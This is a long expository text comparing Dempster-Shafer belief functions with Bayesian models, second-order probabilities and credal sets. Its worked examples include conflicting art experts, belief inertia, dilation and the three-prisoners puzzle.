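Wise and Henrion point out another problem with beliefs that depend on ruling things out for certain. If there is even a tiny chance that Fred is wrong when he speaks carefully, his word no longer proves anything, and the belief in "not icy" drops from 0.8 to zero. Similarly, if every DNA exclusion might be mistaken, the evidence rules out nobody on the island, and the belief in the man's guilt is zero. The modeller can avoid this by treating a mistake as a separate outcome with its own small probability. Kerkvliet and Meester do something similar for profiles that the laboratory cannot read. If each person has a probability q of being clearly excluded, the belief becomes q^N. With N = 100 others, lowering q from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the belief from 0.37 to 0.13.

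### The charge of base-rate neglect

A Bayesian may object that leaving out the prior is *base-rate neglect*, the mistake of judging a case by its particular evidence while ignoring how common the condition is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test is positive for everyone who is ill and for 10% of healthy people. A positive result, taken alone, puts 0.9 on "ill" and 0.1 on the frame. But if 100,000 people take the test, all 100 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy will test positive. Only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease, so a doctor who treated 0.9 as the probability of illness would greatly overestimate it.

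The objection is sound when the frequency is known, but a known frequency is evidence and can be entered into the calculation as such. For a person picked at random from this population, this evidence assigns a mass of 0.001 to "ill" and 0.999 to "healthy". Combining it with the test by Dempster's rule gives "ill" a mass of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.0999), or about 0.0099, the same as the Bayesian answer. Entering the frequency as the base rate a in P = b + a × u would give 0.9001, because the formula would apply it only to the 0.1 that the test left uncommitted.

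A prior that someone adopts for want of anything better differs from one based on records. Shafer used such a prior when he tried a Bayesian analysis of his Kansas house. He had good reason to think that an inside partition had once been an outer wall, and gave this a prior of 0.96. He then had to divide the 0.96 among three more detailed possibilities and the remaining 0.04 among four, and he divided both evenly because he knew of no reason to do otherwise. This gave a prior of 0.66 that the section with the concrete floor was the older one and 0.34 that the partition rested on that floor, although he had meant to be neutral about both. No records supported those numbers, so leaving them out would not have neglected a base rate.

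The same test applies to the visitor's 0.7. If 70 of the last 100 similar pictures were genuine, she has evidence in case A, and 0.7 is a reasonable probability in both cases. If she chose 0.7 only because she had to choose something, a belief function that leaves it out describes her evidence better. Shafer assigns a mass function to a sales record just as he does to an expert's verdict, but not to a number with no evidence behind it.

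Many real frequencies fall between these extremes because they come from a population that may not represent the patient. For example, the disease may be more common among people who see a doctor than among the public. Discounting can express this doubt, but it has a large effect. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the figure of one in 1,000 does not apply to this patient, and so moves a tenth of the mass based on that figure to the frame. After a positive test, the belief in "ill" is 0.48 instead of 0.01, the belief in "healthy" is 0.47, and 0.05 remains on the frame. These masses are close to those in case B, with the frequency and the test in place of the two experts.

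A Bayesian with the same doubt would have to estimate how common the disease is among patients to whom the figure does not apply. If one in 100 of those patients has the disease, the probability of illness after a positive test is still about 2%. The doctor who discounts the frequency arrives at a belief of 0.48 only by leaving out this estimate.

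## How fuller probability models recover the difference

A Bayesian visitor who assigns probability one half in both case A and case B can still distinguish the cases through her other probabilities, as Savage did for Popper's coin. Other writers have developed this reply in far more detail.

### Weight, balance and specificity

In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes separated the balance of the evidence from its amount, which he called *weight*. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, depending on which side it favours, but he thought it always adds weight, giving the conclusion a more substantial basis. The chapter on weight, *The Weight of Arguments* (2012) in the collected edition, opens with his doubts about the importance of the question, and he thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. *Keynesian Uncertainty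 and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he returned to the idea years later in his *General Theory*, where he warned against relying on "very uncertain" matters when forming expectations and referred readers to the earlier chapter to explain that he did not mean "very improbable".

Peden illustrates weight with an example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A bag contains red and black beans in an unknown proportion. If half the beans in a sample are red, that suggests half the beans in the bag are red, but a sample of 1,000 beans justifies much more confidence than a sample of two.

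But Peden doubts that new evidence always adds weight. Suppose an urn holds 100 lottery tickets, of which 10 are blue, so the probability of drawing a blue one is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is between 0.2 and 1. You now know more, but your evidence about the draw is vaguer.

The philosopher James Joyce divided evidence along three dimensions. *Balance* is how far the evidence favours a proposition over its negation, *weight* is how much relevant evidence there is, and *specificity* is how well the evidence discriminates between the possible answers. In all three painting cases the balance is even, but the weight is close to zero in case A and substantial in case B. Ellsberg's urn shows why specificity is a separate dimension. A full count of the 60 balls that are not red would not favour black over yellow if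 the counter recorded only "not red".

In one of Joyce's examples, Jacob and Emily know that somebody picked an urn at random from four. Each urn holds three balls, and the number of blue ones is 0, 1, 2 or 3; the rest are green. Jacob and Emily both start with a probability of 1/2 that the next ball will be blue. Suppose Emily watches two draws, one blue and one green, with each ball returned to the urn, while Jacob sees nothing. Emily can rule out the urns with only one colour. The other two remain equally probable, so her probability is still 1/2. If both of them then see a blue ball, Jacob's probability that the next ball will be blue rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, but Emily's rises only to 5/9, or about 0.56.

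The probability of one half is therefore more stable for Emily than for Jacob, and a Bayesian can see this in their probabilities for the four urns. More evidence does not always make a probability more stable, though. If Emily saw nine more balls of each colour, she would have ten times as many observations, but the two remaining urns would still be equally probable and her probability of one half would be no more stable.

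### Probabilities of probabilities

The same idea works when a chance can take any value between 0 and 1. A *second-order* probability is a probability for the value of another probability, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. Statisticians often represent it with a *beta distribution*, which has two parameters. Beta(1,1) gives every value of the chance equal weight. Each head adds 1 to the first parameter, and each tail adds 1 to the second. The probability of heads on the next toss is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

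Someone who starts with a Beta(1,1) prior and sees 100 heads and 100 tails ends with Beta(101,101). Her probability of heads is 1/2 before and after. Five heads in a row at the start would have raised it to 6/7, or 0.857, but five more heads after the 200 tosses raise it only to 106/207, or 0.512. This difference is visible in her distribution before she sees the five heads, because the 200 tosses reduce its standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.035.

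Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argued that higher-order probabilities need no special theory, because an ordinary joint distribution over the coin's chance of heads and the result of the toss contains the same information. The probability of heads is then the average of the possible chances, each weighted by its probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise derives second-order probabilities entirely from the original model.

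The physicist E. T. Jaynes wanted to extend the idea to any proposition A, whether or not anyone can repeat the trial. He introduced a further proposition, A_p, which says roughly that the probability of A is p regardless of anything else you may have been told. If f(p | E) is the distribution over these propositions given evidence E, then:

P(A | A_p, E) = p

P(A | E) = ∫ p f(p | E) dp

If a coin is known to be fair, the distribution over p, its chance of heads, puts all the probability on p = 1/2. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the distribution puts half on p = 0 and half on p = 1. The probability of heads is 1/2 in both cases, but a single toss reveals p for the second coin and leaves the distribution for the first unchanged.

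Critics say this is not new, because statisticians already use *hierarchical models*, in which an unknown parameter governs the observations and has a distribution of its own. In these models, "the parameter equals p" serves the same purpose as A_p. Defenders answer that A_p applies more widely and is a useful way to compress evidence. Someone who keeps the curve can forget the individual observations and still know how readily her opinion should change. For a coin, the calculations are the same, so the dispute in that case is mostly about interpretation.

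It matters more for the painting, which is already either genuine or forged and has no unknown chance of being genuine. If p is the probability the visitor would reach after seeing all possible evidence, its distribution has half its weight at 0 and half at 1 in both case A and case B, because that evidence would presumably reveal the truth. To separate the cases, she has to specify which further discoveries she has in mind.

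### Which discoveries count

Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, builds on the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to explain what it means to be unsure of a probability. For Pearl, a person is unsure of a probability when she can think of fairly likely "contingencies" that would change it substantially. His example is a coin made in a dishonest gambler's basement. It has a 0.8 chance of being fair, a 0.1 chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 0.1 chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, as for an ordinary coin, but its variance across the contingencies is 0.002, compared with practically zero for an ordinary coin.

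Pearl works with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by arrows, usually from cause to effect, with probabilities attached. His contingencies are the direct causes of the event in question and of any observations already made. He excludes the event's consequences. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing it would reveal how the coin landed, but the bell's presence does not make anyone less confident that a normal coin has an even chance.

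In case B, the direct causes of the verdicts include whether each expert's method was sound. With an even prior, there is a 0.474 chance that only the first expert's method was sound, which would make "genuine" certain. There is also a 0.474 chance that only the second's was, which would make "forged" certain, and a 0.053 chance that neither was, which would leave the probability of "genuine" at one half. The visitor's distribution over possible probabilities has the same three numbers as the normalised masses from Dempster's rule.

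Case A is harder for Pearl's measure. There are no verdicts, so only causes that influence whether the painting is genuine or forged can count, such as the supplier's honesty. If the visitor's model includes no such causes, her probability of one half will appear completely firm, as if she knew a great deal. Pearl also accepts that two networks can represent the same joint distribution and still give different levels of confidence, because reversing an arrow changes which variables count as causes. The measure therefore depends on how she arranges her knowledge as well as on her probabilities.

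Pearl thought that belief functions, like single probabilities, can fail to show how far an even chance should be trusted. Suppose a defective machine makes coins of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. The next toss of one of its coins has an even chance of landing heads, and since the odds are known, a belief function puts 0.5 on each result and nothing on the whole frame. Yet most people would distrust that even chance until they had seen the coin land once on each side, which would prove it fair. The masses for the next toss are the same before and after. A belief function on a larger frame that also listed the type of coin would show the change, as would a larger probability model.

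Here a head and a tail increase confidence in one half because the question is about a rate, and a rate of one half should produce mixed results. Two hundred tosses that split evenly can all be accurate observations. But a painting is either genuine or not, so if two experts disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. Counting their verdicts as tosses in a beta distribution would ignore this difference, so the visitor needs a model of the experts.

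### What a disagreement reveals about experts

One approach treats testimony as a measurement that may contain errors. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (2013) does this for sources that report probabilities. The reports may conflict, and a joint distribution describes how they depend on the probabilities they are supposed to measure. A simpler model is enough for experts who say only "genuine" or "forged".

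In case B the visitor knows that each expert is right 95% of the time. Suppose instead that she is unsure whether art experts can detect this forger's work. Either all of them are 95% accurate or all of them are guessing, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. She also gives "genuine" a prior probability of one half.

The probability that two experts disagree is 0.095 if both are accurate and 0.5 if both are guessing. After a disagreement, the probability that the experts are accurate therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.5), or about 0.16. The probability of "genuine" stays at 0.5, since the opposed verdicts cancel whether the experts are accurate or not.

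A third expert now says "genuine". The probability that this verdict is right, and so that the painting is genuine, is 0.16 × 0.95 + 0.84 × 0.5, or about 0.572. If the same expert had been the first to examine the painting, the probability would have been 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. The visitor's probability was one half before the verdict in both situations, but the verdict raises it about three times as much when no experts have disagreed.

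The size of the effect depends on how much she trusted the experts to begin with:

| Initial probability that experts are accurate | The same after a disagreement | "Genuine" after one verdict, no earlier experts | "Genuine" after the same verdict, following a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.725 | 0.572 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.905 | 0.784 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

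The last row is the original case B. If the visitor is certain that experts are 95% accurate, she treats a disagreement as bad luck and learns nothing from it about experts in general. The next verdict of "genuine" raises her probability to 0.95 whether or not two other experts have already disagreed, so her response to it no longer differs between the cases.

The difference remains in her other probabilities. Her probability that the first expert's method is sound was 0.9 before that expert spoke and is 0.474 after the disagreement. If she discovers in case B that this method was unsound, only the verdict of "forged" still counts, and her probability of "genuine" drops from 0.5 to 0.05. In case A, where the expert has not yet given a verdict, the same discovery would leave her at 0.5.

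The first three rows also depend on the assumption that the experts are either all good or all bad. If each expert is instead separately either accurate or guessing, at even odds, the disagreement is no evidence about the third expert's reliability. That expert's verdict of "genuine" raises the visitor's probability to 0.725 with or without the disagreement. Likewise, if a chemical test's reliability is unrelated to the experts', a result with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises her probability from 0.5 to 0.95 either way.

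Disagreement can therefore make a probability of one half more stable, as the two draws did for Emily, but for a different reason. Emily learned about the urn, while the visitor has learned little about the painting and much about the experts. If she began with even odds that the experts were accurate, and twenty of them split evenly, she would be almost certain that they were guessing. Another expert's verdict would then barely change her probability, but a good chemical test would still change it substantially.

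### A Bayesian measure of conflict

A Bayesian can also measure the conflict itself. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a statistic for Bayesian networks, which they added to a program called HUGIN. They reasoned that findings from an ordinary case should support one another, and so should be more probable together than if they were unrelated. For findings x and y, their measure is:

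conf(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y)]

A positive value suggests a conflict. In case B with an even prior, each verdict on its own has a probability of 0.5. The probability that the first expert says "genuine" and the second says "forged" is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The measure is therefore log₂(0.25/0.0475), or about 2.4 bits. If both experts had said "genuine", it would have been about −0.9 bits.

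The ratio 0.25/0.0475 equals 1/0.19, and 0.19 is the mass that remained after Dempster's rule removed the conflict mass of 0.81. So with an even prior, the Bayesian statistic and Shafer's weight of conflict are the same for these two verdicts, apart from the base of the logarithm. They differ when a third expert says "forged". Shafer's weight rises from 1.66 to 2.22, but the Bayesian statistic stays at 2.4 bits because the third expert's agreement with the second offsets the new conflict with the first.

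The Bayesian measure also depends on the prior. It falls to about 2.2 bits if the prior for "genuine" is 0.7, and to about 0.2 bits if the prior is 0.99. A visitor who is nearly sure that the painting is genuine expects an accurate expert to say so, and attributes a verdict of "forged" to one of the expert's occasional mistakes.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate the need for such a measure with Sherlock Holmes, who has a burglar alarm and a seismometer in his house. Dr. Watson calls to say that the alarm has gone off, but the seismometer shows no vibration, not even from someone walking around. The network still produces ordinary-looking probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake. These probabilities don't reveal that the findings fit badly together, but the conflict measure of 4.5 bits does.

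They also tested the conflict measure on part of MUNIN, a medical system for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They asked the model's builder for a set of findings from a healthy patient and were surprised to get a conflict of 23.3 bits. The program could trace the conflict to particular findings, and the builder had given one value as 200 microvolts instead of 540. After the correction, the measure was −1.5.

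A conflict may also come from an unusual but genuine case. A flood, which has a prior probability of one in 1,000, would explain Holmes's findings. Jensen and colleagues show that a hypothesis explains away a conflict if the findings raise its probability by a factor whose logarithm exceeds the conflict measure. Holmes's findings make a flood about 50 times as probable as before. The logarithm of that factor is about 5.6 bits, which exceeds the conflict measure of 4.5, so a flood would explain away the conflict.

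The same check works for the visitor who doubted the experts. If she gives even odds that they are accurate or guessing, their disagreement has a conflict of only 0.75 bits, because she already thought disagreement fairly likely. The disagreement raises the probability that they are guessing from 0.5 to 0.84, a factor of about 1.68, whose base-2 logarithm is also 0.75. If she assumes they are guessing, the conflict is exactly zero, because guesses have no tendency to agree.

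The measure can be positive even when the model is correct, although its average cannot be. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013) describes a correct model in which it is positive 55% of the time. For two experts who are known to be 95% accurate, it is positive in the 9.5% of cases in which they disagree. The sign also depends on which simplified model is used for comparison. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) considers a patient with three positive findings, whose joint probability is 0.0388. If the findings were unrelated, it would be 0.0227, so the measure is negative and there appears to be no conflict. Another simplified model of the same disease gives 0.0551, which makes the measure positive. With either comparison, a positive value is a reason to check the data and the model, much as Smets intended for the mass on the empty set.

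### Belief functions as unfinished probability models

If probability models can do all this, belief functions may be probability models with parts missing. Laskey (2013) argued for this view in *Belief in Belief Functions*, using the story of the spy who sends "banana". The belief in "no attack" was 2/3, the probability of the second code, because in the first code "banana" meant only "I could not find out".

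Laskey then changed only the first code, so that "banana" covers both "no attack" and "I could not find out". The message still implies no attack under the second code and still does not settle the question under the first, so the belief in "no attack" is again 2/3. A Bayesian gets different results. Suppose the prior odds are a to 1 that the spy discovered there would be no attack rather than discovering nothing. In the original version, the message raises these odds to 2a to 1. In the new version, a spy who had discovered there would be no attack would have sent "banana" in either code, so the odds rise to 3a to 1. With even prior odds, the probability of that discovery is 2/3 in the original version and 3/4 in the new one. The two answers differ for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

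The painting example shows the same thing. There, an unsound method gives either verdict with equal chance. Suppose instead that it always gives the verdict "genuine". The belief function after that verdict doesn't change, because an unsound method still proves nothing. But a forgery is now twice as likely to be called genuine by mistake, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 10 and, with an even prior, the Bayesian probability that the painting is genuine falls from 0.95 to 0.91. Dempster's rule already gave a ratio of 10 for the original expert, so it treats an expert who errs at random like one who errs only by saying "genuine".

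Laskey attributes the difference to what each approach conditions on. A belief-function analysis assigns probabilities to the codes but not to what the spy discovered, so it uses the message only to rule out codes that could not have produced it. A Bayesian has a joint distribution over both and conditions fully on the message. When each code gives the message exactly one meaning, the masses match the Bayesian answer if all the spy's possible discoveries were equally probable beforehand. To a Bayesian, anyone who uses the masses as probabilities has tacitly made that assumption. Dempster's rule would then also require assuming that what one source discovered gives no information about what the other discovered, which is hard to believe when both are investigating the same question.

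Shafer does not accept that his theory contains these hidden assumptions. He holds that m(A) is the total chance of the codes under which the message means A, not the probability that the spy discovered A. If there is no sensible way to assign probabilities to her discoveries, he sees no reason to respect what those probabilities would have implied. Laskey leaves the choice to the reader, who must decide whether belief in "no attack" should be higher in the second version.

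In the painting example, the answer depends on what the visitor knows about the experts' mistakes. By assumption, an unsound method is equally likely to err in either direction, and a belief function that ignores this discards evidence. With real experts, she may know how often their methods fail but not which way they tend to err. A Bayesian then has to supply a probability for each direction of error, which a belief function does not require.

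### Where the extra priors come from

The fuller models all need such numbers. The visitor who said one half in case A because she had no evidence must now say how probable it is that experts can detect this forger, and whether the experts' abilities are correlated. If she has no evidence about that either, she faces the same problem of representing ignorance, this time about the experts.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) objects to second-order probabilities because it is odd for a person who is uncertain about a probability to be certain about the probabilities she gives to its possible values. If she is uncertain about those too, she seems to need a third level, and then a fourth. It also argues that the higher levels are no more robust than the first, since a small error in a second-order probability can change a decision just as an error in an ordinary one can.

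The table of expert verdicts shows how large the effect can be. After a disagreement, the third expert's verdict brings the visitor's probability to 0.572 if she began with even odds that experts are accurate, and to 0.927 if she began 99% sure. Both calculations are correct, but if she made up the starting number, most of the difference between the results is arbitrary.

Users of belief functions still have to judge how likely each method is to be sound and whether the two fail independently. But they don't need a prior for the painting itself or a model of how unsound methods behave.

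Laskey mentions that a Bayesian who lacks a prior can also work out how the answer depends on it. This gives a result that does not rest on an invented number. Whatever probability strictly between 0 and 1 the visitor first gives to the experts' being accurate, a disagreement lowers it, because guessers disagree more often than accurate experts do. The next verdict therefore always moves her less than it would have in case A. She needs evidence to say how much less, but to know the direction she needs only some doubt about the experts and some reason to think that they are good or bad together.

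## How sets of probabilities compare

A Bayesian who has no evidence for any particular prior can also replace the single prior with a *credal set*, which is a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold an ordinary probability function. When evidence comes in, each member applies Bayes' rule separately, and the revised functions form the new set.

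In case A, nothing rules out any probability for "genuine", so the visitor's set contains every value from 0 to 1. In case C, it contains only 0.5. Credal sets therefore separate ignorance from known chance as clearly as belief functions do.

Sets of probabilities also offer a partial answer to Norton, who argued that no probability function can represent complete ignorance. The philosopher Yann Benétreau-Dupin gave this answer in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (2015). If the set contains every probability function, then "land", "not land" and each of the four combinations of land and sea have the same range, from 0 to 1, and the ranges need not sum to 1. But each function in the set is still additive, so a function that gives "land" 0.3 gives "not land" 0.7. Benétreau-Dupin accepted that Norton's condition about negation would have to be reformulated or abandoned.

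### Two experts in one set

The visitor can turn case B into a credal set in several ways. One is to treat each verdict as a complete opinion. With a prior of one half, the first verdict alone gives a probability of 0.95 for "genuine", and the second alone gives 0.05. The smallest set that includes both opinions contains only these two values. Many theorists, including the philosopher Isaac Levi, use *convex* sets, which also contain every weighted average of their members. Here that gives the whole interval from 0.05 to 0.95.

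This interval is almost as wide as the one for total ignorance. The visitor would also get it without any disagreement between sources if the gallery had picked the picture at random from 100, of which five were certainly genuine, five were certainly forged and 90 had never been examined. Keeping only the endpoints, 0.05 and 0.95, preserves the disagreement, because each probability in the set then strongly favours one verdict. But it excludes 0.5, the probability a Bayesian with an even prior reaches by using both verdicts.

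The visitor could instead start with the full set from case A and update every member on both verdicts. The likelihood ratios of 19 and 1/19 cancel for each member, so her range for "genuine" is still 0 to 1. Dempster's rule, by contrast, gives "genuine" a belief of 0.474 and a plausibility of 0.526, a narrow interval around 0.5, the probability for a fair coin.

| State | Probabilities allowed for "genuine" |
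|---|---|
| Case A | 0 to 1 |
| Case B, every prior updated on both verdicts | 0 to 1 |
| Case B, the experts' opinions with the gap filled | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Case B, the experts' opinions only | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Case B, Dempster's rule with normalisation | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| Case C | 0.5 |

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped give the field of "imprecise probability" its name, held that missing information and conflicting information both cause imprecision. The filled interval fits this view, and so does Yager's rule, which gives a range from 0.09 to 0.91 in case B. On this view, a wide interval is a reason to distrust any single number. But someone who sees only the interval cannot tell whether the visitor needs more evidence or an explanation of why her evidence conflicts.

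### From belief functions to credal sets

Every normalised belief function corresponds to a credal set, which contains all the probability functions that give each proposition a probability at least as high as its belief. Dividing each mass among the answers in its set, in every possible way, produces these functions. After the first expert's verdict, for example, 0.9 must go to "genuine" and the remaining 0.1 can be split between the two answers in any way, so the probability of "genuine" ranges from 0.9 to 1. A proposition's belief is its lowest probability in the credal set, and its plausibility is its highest.

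Not every set of probabilities corresponds to a belief function. The set that contains only 0.05 and 0.95 does not, because a belief function cannot leave a gap between its two numbers. On a frame with two answers, every interval that includes its endpoints has a matching belief function. On larger frames, some convex sets have none. In Pearl's example of two coin tosses whose connection is unknown, the probability functions that give each toss an even chance form a convex set, but no belief function has the same lower bounds.

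However, credal sets have no counterpart to conflict mass. The correspondence covers only belief functions that assign no mass to the empty set, so converting to a credal set loses the 0.81 that distinguished case B.

### Smith's comparison

Smith uses normalised belief functions, so he accepts that credal sets can represent every distinction that his own model can. He argues for belief functions on other grounds, starting with simplicity. Having no evidence is a very simple situation, and a belief function represents it by putting a mass of 1 on the frame. A credal set represents it by an infinite collection of probability functions, each of which represents much more definite opinions than the person holds. A defender of credal sets can reply that "every probability function" is also a short description, just as two numbers are enough to specify an interval that contains infinitely many.

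Smith also argues that a belief function is easier to interpret. Each of its numbers directly measures support, whereas he thinks nobody has explained how to determine a person's beliefs from a set of probability functions. If only the lowest value for each proposition matters, he says, one might as well discard the set and keep the belief function.

The encyclopedia entry's treatment of Ellsberg's urn suggests that a list of lowest values can omit part of a person's opinion, which includes everything the members of the set agree on. Black and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3, but these ranges don't show that every member's probabilities for the two colours sum to 2/3. The belief of 2/3 in "black or yellow" happens to preserve this fact, but for Pearl's coins no belief function preserves everything the members agree on.

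Smith argues that a credal set cannot represent evidence that affects only one side, such as the mixed-up recording in Smith's detective story. When the range for "a woman" changes from 0–1 to 0.1–1, the range for "a man" must also change, to 0–0.9. But the belief function gives the same limits, as beliefs and plausibilities. The two models differ here only in whether "degree of belief" refers to the lower number or to the whole range.

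Smith's deeper question is why anyone who gives up a single probability should still use probability functions at all. Levi defends credal sets by arguing that a person should keep every probability function she has no warrant to rule out, and so suspend judgement among them. Smith objects that this assumes a probability function would be the right state of belief if she weren't suspending judgement. Suppose a reliable source says only that a woman committed the crime. Smith regards this evidence as definite but unspecific. It supports "a woman did it" but not the guilt of any particular woman, so he sees nothing to suspend judgement about.

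One reason to keep probability functions is that Bayes' rule already specifies how to update each one. Smith ends his case for belief functions with two problems with applying the rule to a whole set of probability functions.

### Belief inertia

Suppose the visitor in case A, whose set of probabilities runs from 0 to 1, hears the first expert say "genuine". A probability of 0.01 rises to 0.16, 0.5 rises to 0.95, and 0.99 rises to 0.9995. Every probability in the set rises except 0 and 1, which don't change, so the set still runs from 0 to 1.

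Removing the two extreme members does not narrow the range, because some member began at about 0.0005 and is now at 0.01, and others began lower still. Ten agreeing experts would not narrow it either. This failure to narrow is called *belief inertia*. Gong and Meng (2017) proved in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that if the range for a proposition is 0 to 1, updating every member by Bayes' rule leaves it there, whatever the evidence, as long as the evidence's probability is at least some fixed positive number for every member.

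With a belief function, the belief in "genuine" does move, from 0 to 0.9. Smith makes this point with an example from the philosopher Roger White. A test tube contains one of two chemicals, X or Y, and a test with 90% accuracy indicates X. White thinks we should obviously be 90% confident in the result. Smith gets this by putting 0.9 on X and 0.1 on the frame. Putting the 0.1 on Y would be more accurate, because if the test is wrong, the tube contains Y. The belief in X is 0.9 either way, so this does not affect his point about inertia.

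A defender of credal sets could start with a narrower range. If the visitor's priors for "genuine" run from 0.1 to 0.9, the first verdict changes the range to 0.68–0.994. If they run from 0.01 to 0.99, it becomes 0.16–0.9995. So the lower limit depends heavily on her starting range. Joyce, who defends credal sets, rejects such restrictions because a person who adopts one acts as if she had evidence she lacks.

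### Dilation

Evidence can also make a credal set wider. Before the expert speaks, every member of the visitor's set gives a probability of 0.9 to the method's being sound. If the verdict is "genuine", a member whose prior for "genuine" is p revises this to:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05)

The result is 0.64 for a prior of 0.1, 0.9 for a prior of 0.5 and 0.94 for a prior of 0.9. Over the whole set, it ranges from 0 to 0.947. A verdict of "forged" gives the same range. The visitor therefore knows in advance that any verdict will replace her precise 0.9 with near-ignorance about the expert's method. Widening that occurs whatever the evidence turns out to be is called *dilation*.

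It is not obviously a mistake here. If the painting is forged, a verdict of "genuine" proves that the method was unsound. How far she should trust the expert now depends on who painted the picture, and she knows nothing about that.

Smith relies on another of White's examples, where dilation seems harder to accept. In a version with the painting, a curator who knows the truth paints over the markings on a fair coin so that nobody else can tell heads from tails, then writes the correct answer on the heads side and the wrong answer on the tails side. The coin lands with "genuine" showing, so it landed heads if the painting is genuine and tails if it is forged. A member of the set that gives "genuine" a probability of p now gives heads the same probability, so the range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval between 0 and 1. Joyce accepts this because the result connects heads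 with the painting. Smith replies that someone with no evidence about the painting has learned nothing about heads.

With Dempster's rule, half the mass starts on heads and half on tails. The result of the toss leaves only "heads and genuine" and "tails and forged", each with a mass of 0.5. Belief in heads stays at 0.5, but belief in "genuine" rises from 0 to 0.5. White thought that the toss should not change anyone's opinion of the written claim. Smith answers that the toss amounts to testimony from a source that is right half the time. If the curator had written the true answer on one face of a 100-sided die and the false answer on the other 99, seeing "genuine" would justify a belief of only 0.01 in that answer.

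The die is informative because "genuine" and "forged" lead to very different beliefs. With the coin, the belief in "genuine" becomes 0.5 whichever word is showing. Gong and Meng call this effect, the opposite of dilation, *contraction* and find it just as unsettling. If the visitor knows that every result will lead her to 0.5, it is hard to see why she should wait for the toss.

Dempster's rule can also cause dilation. In Gong and Meng's hypothetical election poll, respondents may state their candidate (Clinton or Trump) and their party (Democratic or Republican). Of the respondents, 40% answer both questions, 20% give only a party, 20% give only a candidate and 20% answer neither, with the answers split evenly. Clinton's support is between 30% and 70%. When we learn a respondent's party, Dempster's rule widens the range to 28.6%–71.4%, whichever party it is. This is because the rule excludes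 people who named the other party but keeps everyone who left the party question blank, so those who answered neither question make up a larger share of the remainder. Updating the whole credal set gives a much wider range, 16.7%–83.3%.

Gong and Meng prove that Dempster's rule never gives a wider range than updating the whole set. Smith's claim is therefore correct for White's coin but too strong as a general statement about belief functions.

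### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

*The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (Gelman, 2011) returns to an example that the statistician Andrew Gelman devised around 1988. The greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

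| | Heads, before | Boxer wins, before | Heads, after | Boxer wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Belief function | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The ranges for the belief function run from belief to plausibility.) The mathematics is the same as for the curator's coin. With the credal set, ignorance about the fight spreads to the coin, and Gelman objected that this leaves us unable to say anything about the toss. The belief function keeps the coin at one half but also gives the boxer one half, leaving no mass on the whole frame, so ignorance about the fight (case A) can no longer be told apart from a known chance (case C).

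According to Gong and Meng, the right answer depends on what the witness meant. If the witness saw two separate events and noticed that their outcomes happened to match, the credal set seems reasonable, because we do not know how the events are related. If the witness discovered that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer has an even chance, as Dempster's rule implies. The painting in case C fits the second reading, because we are told that the coin toss determined which picture to hang, not just that an earlier toss happened to match the truth.

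Mike Grosskopf, a reader whose letter Gelman published, proposed separating the result of the fight from the boxer's chance of winning beforehand. If every value of that chance is equally likely at first, then after the report the probabilities that the boxer won and that the coin landed heads are both one half. But the distribution over the boxer's earlier chance remains as spread out as before. This removes the puzzle by adding a second-order distribution, the kind of extra prior that a credal set is meant to avoid.

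### Learning that leads to a sure loss

A more serious problem for Dempster's rule appears in an old puzzle about three prisoners. One, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the others who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If C will be paroled, the guard had to name B, but if A will be paroled, the guard could have named B or C, and we do not know how the guard would choose.

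When the guard names B, Dempster's rule keeps the masses of 1/3 on A's parole and 1/3 on C's, and scales each up to 1/2. If the guard had named C, A's chance would also have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Prisoner A can therefore predict that either answer will raise A's chance of parole. Gong and Meng point out that this amounts to assuming both that a guard who is free to choose would always name B and that the same guard would always name C. Under the credal set, A's chance instead dilates from 1/3 to a range between 0 and 1/2, whichever name the guard gives.

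The same thing can happen with the painting. Suppose the visitor adds the expert's possible verdicts to the frame, assigns a mass of 0.9 to a sound method, and splits the 0.1 for an unsound method equally between the two verdicts. If the expert says "genuine", Dempster's rule removes only the 0.05 assigned to an unsound method with a verdict of "forged". The belief that the method is sound rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, and it would rise to the same value if the expert said "forged".

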